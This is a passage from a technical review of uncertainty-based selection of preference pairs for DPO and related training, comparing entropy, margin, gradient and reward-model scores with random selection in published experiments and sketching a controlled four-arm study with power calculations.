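The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so longer answers tend to raise the score. Varied wording also raises it, even when the meaning stays the same. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. If it answers "Sydney" with probability 0.6 and "Canberra" with probability 0.4, its predictive entropy is 0.67 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A model that is always right, but writes "Canberra" half the time and "It's Canberra" the other half, has a slightly higher entropy of 0.69 nats.

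*Semantic entropy* removes the effect of wording by grouping the answers first. In the version that Li and colleagues use, a small language model compares each new answer with one representative of every existing group. The answer joins a group if it and the representative each imply the other, and otherwise it starts a new group. With $p(C_j)$ for the share of answers in group $C_j$,

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_j p(C_j)\,\log p(C_j)$$

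Suppose ten sampled answers are "Sydney" six times, "Canberra" three times and "Melbourne" once. The three groups contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats, or 1.30 bits with the base-2 logarithm that Li and colleagues use. The maximum for ten samples is 2.30 nats, which occurs when all ten differ in meaning.

If all ten samples are "Sydney", the entropy is 0, just as it would be if all ten were "Canberra". A rule that favours high entropy ranks the question at the bottom in either case, so it never selects this confident error. Such errors are fairly common. When Li and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from Llama-3-8B on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, about 12% of the model's hallucinations were identical all ten times.

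### Muldrew and colleagues' two-stage procedure

In active preference learning, Muldrew and colleagues combine predictive entropy with a second score for answer pairs. They tested the method on completing film reviews and summarising Reddit posts, with models of about 0.8 billion parameters. For the summaries, one round works as follows.

1. Draw 8,192 posts at random from a pool of about 20,600.
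2. Have the current model write eight summaries of each post, estimate the predictive entropy, and keep the 2,048 posts with the highest values.
3. Have the model write two summaries of each remaining post, compute the implicit reward margin between them, and keep the 128 pairs with the largest margins.
4. Ask a judge, GPT-4, which summary in each pair is better.
5. Reset the model to its original weights and train it with DPO on all the pairs labelled so far.
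6. Start the next round with the newly trained model, and stop when the labelling budget runs out.

Each round requires generating about 70,000 summaries to choose 128 pairs, or 544 summaries per label. Oh and colleagues reimplemented the two stages and found that a cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as one with random selection.

The margin in step 3 comes from the reward that DPO ties to a model's own probabilities. With $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ for the amounts by which training has changed the log-probabilities of the two answers,

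$$m(x, y_1, y_2) = \beta\,\big|\Delta_1 - \Delta_2\big|$$

The margin can be computed without a label, but it can't distinguish between pairs before training begins, because both changes are zero and every pair has a margin of 0. Accordingly, Muldrew and colleagues saw no clear difference between their selection rules after the first batch.

### Large margins or small ones?

Muldrew and colleagues first select questions with uncertain answers, then the answer pairs that the model ranks with the most certainty. They call the second score "preference certainty" and give priority to pairs with larger margins. Later descriptions make this second stage easy to get backwards. Oh and colleagues call the whole procedure "uncertainty-based", which suggests small margins, although their own formula also maximises the margin. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select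 Preferences for Alignment?*, cite Muldrew and colleagues for the implicit margin, then cite another study as evidence that small margins work better.

The reason for keeping large margins is that a confident ranking may be wrong, in which case the label corrects a large error. The weight that DPO gives a pair shows when this works. If the judge agrees with the model's ranking, the weight is $\sigma(-m)$, and if the judge disagrees, it is $\sigma(m)$. When the judge disagrees with a fraction $e$ of the rankings, the average weight is

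$$\bar{w} = e\,\sigma(m) + (1-e)\,\sigma(-m)$$

| Margin | Weight if the judge agrees | Weight if the judge disagrees | Average, if the judge disagrees as often as the margin implies | Average, if the judge disagrees 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

A large margin raises the average weight only if the model's confident rankings are wrong more than half the time. If the margins are well calibrated, pairs with a margin near 0 get the most weight. Muldrew and colleagues argue for choosing large-margin pairs early in training, when the rankings are often wrong, and the large-margin pairs they chose included many confident mistakes. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, argue that as the rankings improve, this rule increasingly picks pairs that the model already orders correctly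 and has little left to learn from.

Some rules that favour small margins select pairs after labelling, which makes them less different from rules that favour large margins than they sound. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) use a separate model that has already been through preference training. They subtract its implicit reward for the rejected answer from its implicit reward for the chosen answer, and keep roughly the lowest tenth of pairs. Because they rank the signed difference, pairs where that model strongly prefers the rejected answer come first. These pairs have large absolute margins, so Muldrew and colleagues' rule would favour them too.

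A strong contradiction between model and label can also mean that the label is wrong. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the language model's implicit reward favoured the right one by 5.5. A score that adds the two gaps gives this pair 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and would rank it among the most valuable. Huang and colleagues instead subtract the absolute gap in implicit reward from the absolute gap in the reward model's scores, which gives the pair 0.7, below the average of 1.3 for this score.

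### Gradients and disagreeing reward models

The weight in the table is only one factor in a training step. The other is how the two answers' gradients differ, which Lin and colleagues use as the basis of their score. Let $g$ be the gradient of the first answer's implicit reward minus that of the second. It describes the direction in which training on the pair would move the weights. The score is

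$$u(x, y_1, y_2) = \sqrt{g^{\top} V^{-1} g}$$

where the matrix $V$ adds up $g g^{\top}$ over all the pairs selected so far, plus a multiple of the identity matrix. Suppose $V$ starts as the identity and the first selected pair has $g = (1, 0)$. Another pair with the same $g$ now scores 0.71, while one with $g = (0, 1)$ still scores 1. The rule therefore picks pairs that would change the model in ways the earlier labels have not.

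Lin and colleagues derive the score from a bound on the error in the estimated reward difference. The proof covers very wide, fully connected networks, and one step is still unproved for transformers, the architecture of current language models. To make the score affordable, they compute gradients only for a LoRA add-on and compress each one to 8,192 numbers. They also scale every gradient to the same length, because the length of an answer would otherwise affect its score. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the bias would favour long answers or short ones.)

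The score depends on the model being trained, and Lin and colleagues give evidence that it should. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two sets of examples and then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. One of these datasets produced the highest win rate for one version and the lowest for the other.

A separate reward model can also supply uncertainty. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) attaches many small networks to one frozen language model, and each network predicts an answer's reward. The average prediction is the reward estimate, and the standard deviation measures how much the networks disagree. Suppose answer A has an estimated reward of 1.0 ± 0.2, B has −1.0 ± 0.2 and C has 0 ± 1.0. Within these ranges, the probability that a judge prefers A to B is between 0.83 and 0.92, but the probability that the judge prefers A to C is between 0.45 and 0.90.

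A rule based on the widest range would send a pair containing C to the judge. Melikidze and colleagues also propose DeltaUCB, which uses the highest upper limit and would pick A and B. As with margins, one can use the same estimates to find either doubtful pairs or clear contrasts. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) adds a preference for questions unlike those already chosen, so a batch doesn't fill with near-duplicates.

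The table compares what the scores require before anyone labels a pair.

| Score | Computation required | What it ranks highest |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | About eight sampled answers per question | Questions with scattered, variously worded or long answers |
| Semantic entropy | About ten sampled answers per question and up to 90 checks of whether one implies another | Questions whose answers differ in meaning |
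| Implicit reward margin | The probabilities of two answers under the current model and the reference model | Pairs whose relative probability training has changed most |
| Gradient score | A gradient for each answer, recomputed after each round of training | Pairs unlike those already labelled |
| Reward-model disagreement | One pass through the reward model per answer, and retraining after each batch | Pairs with the least certain verdict |

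Of the five scores, only semantic entropy is meant to compare answers by meaning, and none measures whether an answer is true. Two correct answers to the same factual question, written in different styles, could have a large margin between them or very different gradients.

### Correctness labels already select for uncertainty

Pairing right answers with wrong ones, as in the FactualBench experiments, leaves out questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. How strongly this favours uncertain questions can be worked out. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and a developer samples two answers independently. The first is right and the second wrong with probability $p(1-p)$, and the reverse order is equally likely, so

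$$P(\text{one right, one wrong}) = 2p(1-p)$$

With $n$ samples, the chance of getting at least one answer of each kind is $1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$. The last column of the table gives the semantic entropy the question would have if all the wrong answers were the same.

| Chance of a right answer ($p$) | Usable pair from two samples | Usable pair from eight samples | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
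| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The values in the second and last columns rise and fall together. A random sample of questions with correctness labels has therefore already gone through a kind of uncertainty filter before DPO starts, so an explicit uncertainty rule can add less.

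Correctness labels are a better filter than entropy in one respect, because they can exclude questions for which every sampled answer is wrong. If ten samples split 6, 3 and 1 between "Sydney", "Melbourne" and "Perth", the entropy is still 0.90, but no answer is right, so there is no usable pair. Filtering by entropy would select some of these questions, many of them about facts the model has never stored.

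The filter also works only if the labeller can reject a pair. Muldrew and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to choose one of the two texts even if neither was very good, so every pair entered training. On factual questions, a judge with that instruction would also rank one false answer above another.

An explicit score is worth more when labels are expensive. Suppose the model always succeeds or always fails on 80% of the questions in a pool, and has $p = 0.6$ on the rest. With two answers per question, random selection yields a usable pair 9.6% of the time, so finding 100 usable pairs means checking about 1,040. A rule that perfectly identified the uncertain questions would reduce that to about 210. If a doctor checks the answers, the saving could easily justify the computation. But a script that compares strings needs almost no computation to label answers, far less than it takes to sample eight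 or ten of them and compute an entropy.

A score can also help when developers can draw only a few samples per question. At $p = 0.9$, two samples give a usable pair 18% of the time and eight give one 57% of the time. A signal that takes little compute, such as the model's token probabilities in a single answer, could indicate which questions to sample more, but a score that itself takes ten samples would not save any compute.

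### Ambiguous questions and unreliable references

A model's answers can vary because a question has several good answers. Asked who played Sherlock Holmes, a model might name three actors in a 6–3–1 split, all correctly. The entropy is 0.90, as in the example with the three cities, but there is no error to correct. If the reference lists only one actor, the grader marks the other correct answers as wrong, and DPO then makes them less likely. Disagreement among reward models may be less affected by questions with several good answers, because the models can all rate two equally good answers as about equal.

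Unreliable grading creates false uncertainty in a similar way. Suppose a model always answers 800 questions correctly, in varying words, and answers another 200 correctly with probability $p = 0.6$. The grader wrongly rejects 5% of right answers, independently each time. Sampling two answers per question then produces about 174 pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer, but in 83 of them both answers are correct. A 5% error rate affects almost half the pairs because most of the correctly graded answers belong to questions where both answers got the same grade, and those questions produce no pair. Semantic entropy would help, since it would group "Canberra" with "It's Canberra" and show that the two answers agree.

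Real graders can be much less reliable than this. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) graded the same TruthfulQA answers in two ways. A word-overlap script marked 25.9% as correct and left 36.5% undecided, while a small language model marked 54.6% as correct. Preference judges are also inconsistent. Muldrew and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge 50 pairs twice. GPT-3.5 repeated its verdict only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random choice and over 90% for GPT-4.

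### When a model's samples become alike

Entropy scores are useful only when a model's sampled answers vary, and post-training can reduce that variation. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions from models at different stages of training and grouped answers whose spelling overlapped enough. If all ten answers fall into one group, the semantic entropy is 0.

| Model and stage | Questions with a single group | Groups per question | Semantic entropy (nats) |
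|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.0% | 9.28 | 2.17 |
| Mistral 7B, after SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 | 2.02 |
| Mistral 7B, after SFT and DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 | 1.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.0% | 9.46 | 2.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after SFT | 0.0% | 9.02 | 2.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 0.5% | 9.31 | 2.17 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 | 2.16 |
| Qwen3-14B, after all post-training | 28.5% | 3.58 | 0.83 |

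Liu concludes that DPO causes the loss of variety and SFT does not, but the numbers support this only weakly. In Mistral, the rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is a difference of five questions, and SFT reduced the number of groups per question as much as DPO did. In Llama, SFT reduced the number of groups, and the later stages reversed most of that drop. The large drop is in Qwen, but no version between the base model and the finished one is public, so nobody can tell which stage caused it. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) tested open-ended prompts and found that answers were already strikingly similar after SFT.

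Whatever the cause, the effect in Qwen is large enough to make an entropy rule unreliable. The sampled answers all fell into a single group for 40% of the 790 TruthfulQA questions when Liu compared their spelling, and for 79% when Liu compared their meanings with an embedding model. In a smaller test, raising the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 lowered the single-group share only from 62% to 38%. The limit on answer length mattered more: in a test of 50 questions, the share was 32% with up to 40 tokens per answer and 8% with up to 200. This difference is partly an artefact, because long texts rarely overlap enough in spelling to be grouped together, but it suggests that short factual answers are the worst case.

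On questions with a single group, semantic entropy can't separate right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. Liu proposes *token entropy* instead, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are, averaged over one answer. Its AUROC on those questions was 0.603, only a little better than chance. Post-training also lowered token entropy in the Mistral models, from 1.175 nats to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, a total drop of 34%, compared with 13% for semantic entropy. But semantic entropy was close to its maximum of 2.30 in these models, so it may not reflect all of the change.

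This matters most for procedures that run in rounds, where each new batch of samples comes from a model that has had more preference training. If that training makes the samples more alike, more questions tie at zero. Correctness labels don't solve the problem, because ten copies of the same wrong answer contain no right answer to pair it with. A right answer from another model can complete the pair, but Zhang and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4's answers shows that such mixed pairs can give very bad results.

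In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) try to find confident errors before training on them. Their method is for mathematics and physics problems, and it uses the model's most frequent answer as the chosen one, so without a check it would train the model on a wrong answer whenever that answer was the most common. They send a judge the problems on which the model's sampled answers agree least. They also send some on which the answers agree, picking those whose internal representations are furthest from problems the judge has already confirmed the model solved. Distance may be a reasonable warning sign for an unfamiliar kind of problem, but it seems less promising for isolated facts, since a birthday the model has wrong can look just like one it has right.

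## Choosing by uncertainty compared with choosing at random

The most direct test of an uncertainty score would be to train one copy of a model on preference pairs chosen by the score and another on pairs drawn at random from the same pool, then count each copy's false answers to factual questions. Several differently worded literature searches found no such study. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from preference training for harmlessness, instruction following and mathematics, and from supervised fine-tuning on medical questions. Some of these studies changed which questions the model trained on, and others changed which two answers to each question formed the pair.

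### A random draw against the two-stage rule

Oh and colleagues tested a selection rule from Muldrew and colleagues, which keeps the questions with the highest predictive entropy and then the answer pairs with the largest implicit reward margin. Both the questions and the pairs differed from those in the random runs, but the same judge labeled the pairs.

The four models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. Each generated new answers throughout its 625 training steps, and the researchers repeated every condition with three random seeds. The prompts covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges ranged from a weak reward model (DeBERTa) through two stronger ones (Skywork and the safety model Beaver) to three versions of GPT-5. The main measure was the win rate, or how often the judge preferred the trained model's answer to that of the model before DPO. To check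 for damage, the researchers also measured average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

Random selection had a higher average win rate than the uncertainty rule in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, but lower benchmark accuracy in 16. Chance could easily produce splits like these. With the GPT-5 judges, however, random selection had the higher win rate in all six combinations.

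| Task, model and judge | Win rate, random (%) | Win rate, uncertainty (%) | Accuracy change, random (points) | Accuracy change, uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-5-mini | 85.5 | 78.5 | +0.06 | +1.18 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, GPT-5-mini | 68.5 | 65.1 | +0.33 | +0.79 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 54.7 | 49.0 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
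| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5-mini | 58.1 | 51.6 | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5-nano | 53.4 | 49.1 | +0.31 | −0.04 |

On general instructions, Qwen2.5-7B performed about as well after training with the uncertainty rule as it did before. A cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the rule and 9 seconds without it. Oh and colleagues suggest that a capable model's own answers already provide many informative pairs, so a random sample captures most of what the model can learn from them.

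### Training runs that collapsed

The strongest evidence for selecting by uncertainty in these experiments comes from Gemma-2B on harmlessness. With Beaver as judge, benchmark accuracy rose by 0.06 points under the uncertainty rule and fell by 9.55 points under random selection. With DeBERTa as judge, it fell by 0.39 points under the uncertainty rule and 12.35 points under random selection.

These averages include a few disastrous runs. The −9.55 average had a standard deviation of 15.9 points across the three seeds, consistent with one run losing about 28 points and the other two almost nothing. In a Gemma run with the Beaver judge that Oh and colleagues tracked, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to zero while the win rate rose above 70%, presumably because an empty answer can't be harmful.

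Uncertainty-based selection also failed in some settings where random sampling didn't. When Llama-3.2-3B was trained on general instructions with DeBERTa as judge, accuracy fell by 9.42 points under the uncertainty rule and rose by 1.11 points under random selection. If every condition with a standard deviation above 10 points contains one collapsed run, then six of the 81 random runs collapsed, compared with three of the 81 uncertainty-selected runs, a difference that could be due to chance. Oh and colleagues conclude that the rule may steady training in fragile settings, but that the extra computation it requires makes it hard to recommend as a default.

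They also list the limits of their study. They tested no model above 7 billion parameters. They tested only one selection rule, and a rule that favours varied questions might do better. Their prompts came from two datasets, and they did not control the topics or difficulty.

These results are limited as evidence about hallucination, mainly because none of the tasks measured factual recall and a high win rate is weak evidence that a model's answers are true. With DeBERTa as judge, models often won more than 90% of comparisons while losing over 10 points of accuracy. One collapsed model answered a question about what naphthalene does with a remark about an election. Choosing by uncertainty might also be more useful for factual questions, because a question the model sometimes gets right is more likely to yield one true and one false answer, an advantage that harmlessness prompts don't offer.

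### Pairs with a clear difference in quality

Melikidze and colleagues used the same prompts throughout and varied only the rule for picking which two answers to compare. They had 30 open models answer each of about 60,000 prompts. Each rule picked two of the 30 answers to a prompt, and a judge model rated both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The answer with the higher average rating became the preferred one. They then trained Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, with DPO on the pairs from each rule. Before this training, the model scored 46.8% on TruthfulQA.

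| Rule for picking two of the 30 answers | Gain on TruthfulQA (points) | Average gain on four tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +5.6 | +4.6 |
| Most uncertain verdict (InfoMax) | +1.8 | +1.6 |
| Large predicted gap, with some randomness (DRTS) | +14.3 | +12.7 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | +13.7 | +12.0 |
| Best and worst of all 30, as rated by the judge | +15.0 | +11.1 |
| Always a 32-billion-parameter model over a 0.6-billion one, with no judge | +13.0 | +13.7 |

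The researchers treat differences of 0.8 points or more as significant, so these are large effects. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB did better on average than models trained on 60,000 random pairs. A developer who pays for each label could therefore get better results with at most a sixth of the labels.

Choosing the most doubtful pairs did worse than choosing at random, so the result is not evidence for that method. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes margin-based selection, which looks for pairs where one answer is clearly better, from uncertainty-based selection, which looks for ambiguous pairs. In this experiment, pairs with a clear contrast worked much better. DRTS and DeltaUCB use uncertainty estimates, but the fixed rule in the last row did about as well without any.

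The pairs chosen by the fixed rule were much worse than random ones for training a reward model, and the rule's advantage shrank with two alternatives to DPO. Random selection also did much better with those alternatives than with DPO, though only on large datasets. The benefit of a selection rule therefore depends partly on the training algorithm.

When pairs are built from the trained model's own answers, the choice of answers can also affect how useful the pairs are. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) had each of four models write 200 answers to every prompt and scored them with a reward model. From each set they took seven answers: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, the one nearest the mean, and those nearest one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings, keeping the prompts and reward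 model the same. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2, with win rates adjusted for answer length.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 23.8 |
| Better of two samples | Worse of two samples | 31.9 |
| Highest of 200 | Lowest of 200 | 43.1 |
| Two standard deviations above the mean | Two below | 48.2 |
| Highest of 200 | Two standard deviations above the mean | 25.9 |

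A pair drawn from only two samples is random, so the second row serves as a random baseline. Training on labeled random pairs raised the win rate by 8.1 points. Choosing better pairs added another 16.3 points, about twice the gain from the rest of the training.

But the best pairing needed 200 scores per prompt, compared with two for the random pair. The difference hardly matters when a reward model does the scoring, but human experts would have a hundred times as much work.

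A wide gap also makes the label more reliable. If scores follow a bell curve, two random answers differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, while the pairing that worked best differs by four. If half the variance in scores reflects real quality and half is the reward model's error, the label would be right 75% of the time for a random pair and 99.8% of the time for a pair four standard deviations apart. Selecting such pairs improves the preference signal without changing the reward model. Reliability can't be the whole explanation, because the highest and lowest of 200 answers are even further apart and gave worse results, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to overfitting on outliers.

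The benefit was less clear on TruthfulQA, their test of truthfulness. They always used the worst of five answers as the rejected one and took the chosen answer from increasingly large samples. Accuracy rose from 36.0% before training to 40.6% when the chosen answer came from a sample of five, but was 39.7% with a sample of 200. They did not report TruthfulQA results for random pairs.

Wide gaps might also hurt factuality if they come from mixing sources. *Mask-DPO* (2025) found that pairs written by another model improved factuality far less than pairs written by the model being trained. When only the preferred answers came from prompts with documents, factuality fell below its starting point. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar collapse in their FactualBench experiments. Developers who want clear contrasts for factual training would therefore do better to choose them from the model's own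 answers.

### Mathematics and physics problems

Mathematics and physics problems, like factual questions, have answers that a grader can check. Xu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing problems, with 300 labelled pairs in each of four rounds. GPT-5 labelled the pairs with access to the reference answers. The baseline methods in the table differ only in which pairs they selected for labelling. The table shows percent accuracy after the fourth round.

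| Model and test | Before training | Random | Entropy | Entropy and preference certainty | CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 23.5 | 34.6 | 36.6 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 4.6 | 12.1 | 12.9 | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, WebInstruct (physics) | 7.7 | 9.6 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 88.4 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 69.2 | 70.9 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 75.7 |
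| Qwen3-4B, WebInstruct (physics) | 35.9 | 44.1 | 47.8 | 52.5 | 54.0 |

Entropy combined with preference certainty beat random selection in five of the six rows, by 1.0 to 8.4 points. This is the best evidence for uncertainty scores in preference training. The 4.8-point lead for Llama on GSM8K is about 2.6 standard errors on that test's 1,319 questions. However, the main results don't report the spread between training runs, and accuracy could change a lot from round to round. With random selection, Llama's physics score fell from 7.7% to 4.7% after two rounds, then rose to 9.6% after four.

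It's also unclear which pairs the combined rule favoured. Xu and colleagues describe preference certainty as prioritising pairs the model ranks with low confidence, whereas Muldrew and colleagues prioritised those it ranks with high confidence.

Besides changing how pairs are selected, CoAct, the paper's own method, trains on pairs that the model labels itself and on new problems that the model writes. Without those additions, Llama scored 36.4% on GSM8K, 12.0% on MATH and 13.5% on the physics problems. The choice of which pairs to label thus accounts for 1.8 points of CoAct's 9.0-point lead over random selection on GSM8K, 3.9 of 6.4 points on physics, and none of the lead on MATH.

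CoAct's check for confident errors did find mistakes that entropy would miss. Between 83% and 87% of the answers it flagged were wrong.

Results from reinforcement learning are less favourable to uncertainty scores. In *Learn More with Less*, Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on a tenth of the MATH problems and varied only how those problems were chosen. Over five seeds, accuracy averaged 31.0% with random problems and 30.8% with the problems where the model assigned the lowest probability to its own answers. Training on all the problems gave 33.2%.

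They had more success with a score that also uses correctness, favouring problems on which the model is less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Models trained on the 30% of the data chosen by this score matched or beat those trained on all of it. But computing the score requires a reference answer for every candidate problem, so this method reduces the amount of training but not the number of labels needed.

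Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, avoid labelling the whole pool. Their method, DOTA, sorts questions into groups and has a reward model label pairs from a few questions in each. It then draws more questions from the groups in which the model gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. A bonus for neglected groups keeps the data varied. The score for a pair is

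$$\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. This measures disagreement between the model and the labels, which isn't the same as the model's uncertainty.

DOTA and its random baseline each used 30% of the questions per round, and their total computation differed by less than 7%. The table gives average accuracy over three runs on MMLU, which depends partly on factual knowledge.

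| Model | After SFT | Random 30% | DOTA's 30% | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 54.2 | 59.1 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.5 | 76.2 | 77.9 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.8 | 63.4 | 65.4 | 65.9 |

DOTA beat random selection by 1.7 to 3.0 points, or 10% to 43% of its total gain over SFT. This is the strongest evidence among the preference-training studies that choosing questions can improve answers that depend on knowledge. DOTA also kept its lead on open-ended tasks when the researchers switched to a weaker reward model.

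Some of the advantage could come from answer length. The score sums log-probabilities over all tokens without adjusting for length, so it tends to favour pairs in which the chosen answer is longer. That would be a bigger problem in a test of long factual answers than in a multiple-choice exam.

### Medical questions

Only one of these studies counted errors on mostly factual questions, and it used supervised fine-tuning without preference pairs. In *Perturbation-Based Data Selection for Medical Question Answering*, Wu, Yu and Rus (2026) chose 128 training questions from each of five medical datasets and fine-tuned MedGemma-4B, a medical model with 4 billion parameters. They varied only the choice of questions. The model had to pick an option in the test, so every answer that wasn't right was an error.

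They drew the 128 questions for their random baseline from the 512 with the highest entropy, not from the whole pool. The baseline's accuracy averaged 51.4% over the five datasets, compared with 51.7% for the 128 questions with the highest entropy. Taking the most uncertain questions instead of a random sample of fairly uncertain ones therefore made almost no difference.

Two of the pools had no more than 512 questions, so their random samples came from the whole pool. On MedExpQA, choosing high-entropy questions gave 51.2% accuracy and choosing at random gave 51.8%, a gap of less than one question in a test of 121. On MedMCQA, which had 4,096 test questions, high entropy gave 38.0% and random selection 36.1%. If that result holds up, choosing uncertain questions prevented about 78 errors.

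Wu and colleagues got better results with a different score, which measures how far the leading option's advantage shrinks when random noise is added to the model's final internal representation of a question. Ranking the uncertain questions by this shrinkage gave an average accuracy of 53.6%, 2.2 points above the random baseline. The lead over random was 0.8 points with 256 questions, and it varied widely between runs. The researchers developed this score after seeing earlier results, which makes it more likely that the improvement was due to chance.

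They also tested their two noise-based rules with and without the entropy filter. The filter removed questions in nine settings, and for each rule it raised accuracy in five of those nine. MedGemma had already been trained on data from four of the five dataset families, so these results may not hold for a model without earlier training on the subject.

### Crossing the choice of questions with the labels

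None of these studies separates the effect of selection from that of the labels on factual errors. Chaduvula and colleagues corrected the labels on a fixed set of pairs, and Newman and colleagues compared filtered claims with random ones, but neither study varied both selection and labels independently. An experiment with four arms could do so:

- uncertain questions with correctness labels
- random questions with correctness labels
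- uncertain questions with shuffled labels
- random questions with shuffled labels

The model would write several answers to each question, and a grader would pair a right answer with a wrong one. In the arms with correctness labels, the right answer would be labeled as preferred. In the shuffled arms, a coin toss would decide which answer in each pair gets that label. Shuffling would leave the questions and answers the same and remove only the labels' information about correctness.

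All the numbers in this table are invented. They give the percentage of test questions that the model answers falsely after training.

| | Random questions | Uncertain questions | Effect of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness labels | 28 | 26 | 2 points fewer errors |
| Shuffled labels | 40 | 41 | 1 point more errors |
| Effect of the labels | 12 points fewer errors | 15 points fewer errors | |

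If the model made errors on 40% of questions before training, training on randomly chosen questions would lower that rate by 12 points, compared with 14 points for questions the model was uncertain about. If choosing by uncertainty reduced errors only when the labels were correct, that would suggest it works by finding questions whose labels the model learns more from. If it also reduced errors with shuffled labels, there would have to be another explanation, such as the model abstaining more often. The experiment should therefore count correct answers and abstentions as well as errors.

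With DPO, shuffled labels are a fairly clean control. Opposite labels on the same pair push the model in opposite directions, and at the start of training they cancel exactly. Over many pairs, random labels should therefore leave the model close to where it began. But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and any trait that correlates with correctness. If right answers tend to be shorter, for example, correctness labels also teach the model to be brief, and the measured effect of the labels would include that change. Matching the lengths of the two answers would prevent this.

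Random questions produce fewer usable pairs, so the researchers would also have to decide whether to compare the methods on the same number of graded questions or the same number of training pairs. If the number of graded questions is the same, choosing by uncertainty gives more pairs to train on, and the comparison tests which method makes better use of a fixed amount of grading. Matching the number of training pairs means grading more random questions, but it tests whether uncertain questions make better training data. A selection method could beat random choice in the first comparison and only match it in the second.

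### How many test questions and training runs

A two-point difference is hard to detect. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level. If each arm answers its own independent sample of test questions, with true error rates $p_1 = 0.28$ and $p_2 = 0.26$, the number of questions per arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.394}{0.0004} \approx 7{,}700$$

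Detecting the 12-point effect of the labels on random questions would take only about 240 questions per arm. With 1,000 questions, the size of SimpleQA Verified, the chance of detecting the two-point effect of selection would be about 17%. Many studies could therefore miss a small real benefit. Those that report a significant benefit from a test this size will tend to exaggerate it, because only an unusually large difference would reach significance.

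Testing both models on the same questions helps, because questions that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise to the comparison. Suppose only the model trained on uncertain questions answers correctly on 6% of the test questions, and only the model trained on random ones does on another 4%. About 1,950 shared test questions would then be enough to detect the difference.

More test questions can't remove the variation between training runs. Two runs of the same method differ in the order of the examples and the answers the model samples, and with random selection they also differ in which examples are chosen. A very large test of one model trained with each selection method would show that those two models differ, but another pair might differ in the opposite direction.

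Wu and colleagues' results indicate how large this variation can be. Their entropy rule picked the same 128 questions every time, yet three training runs gave average accuracies of 51.2%, 53.3% and 50.4%. The standard deviation is about 1.5 points, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, more than the effect in the invented example. Detecting a two-point effect with 80% power would take about nine runs per arm, even with an unlimited supply of test questions:

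$$\frac{7.84 \times 2 \times 1.5^2}{2^2} \approx 8.8$$

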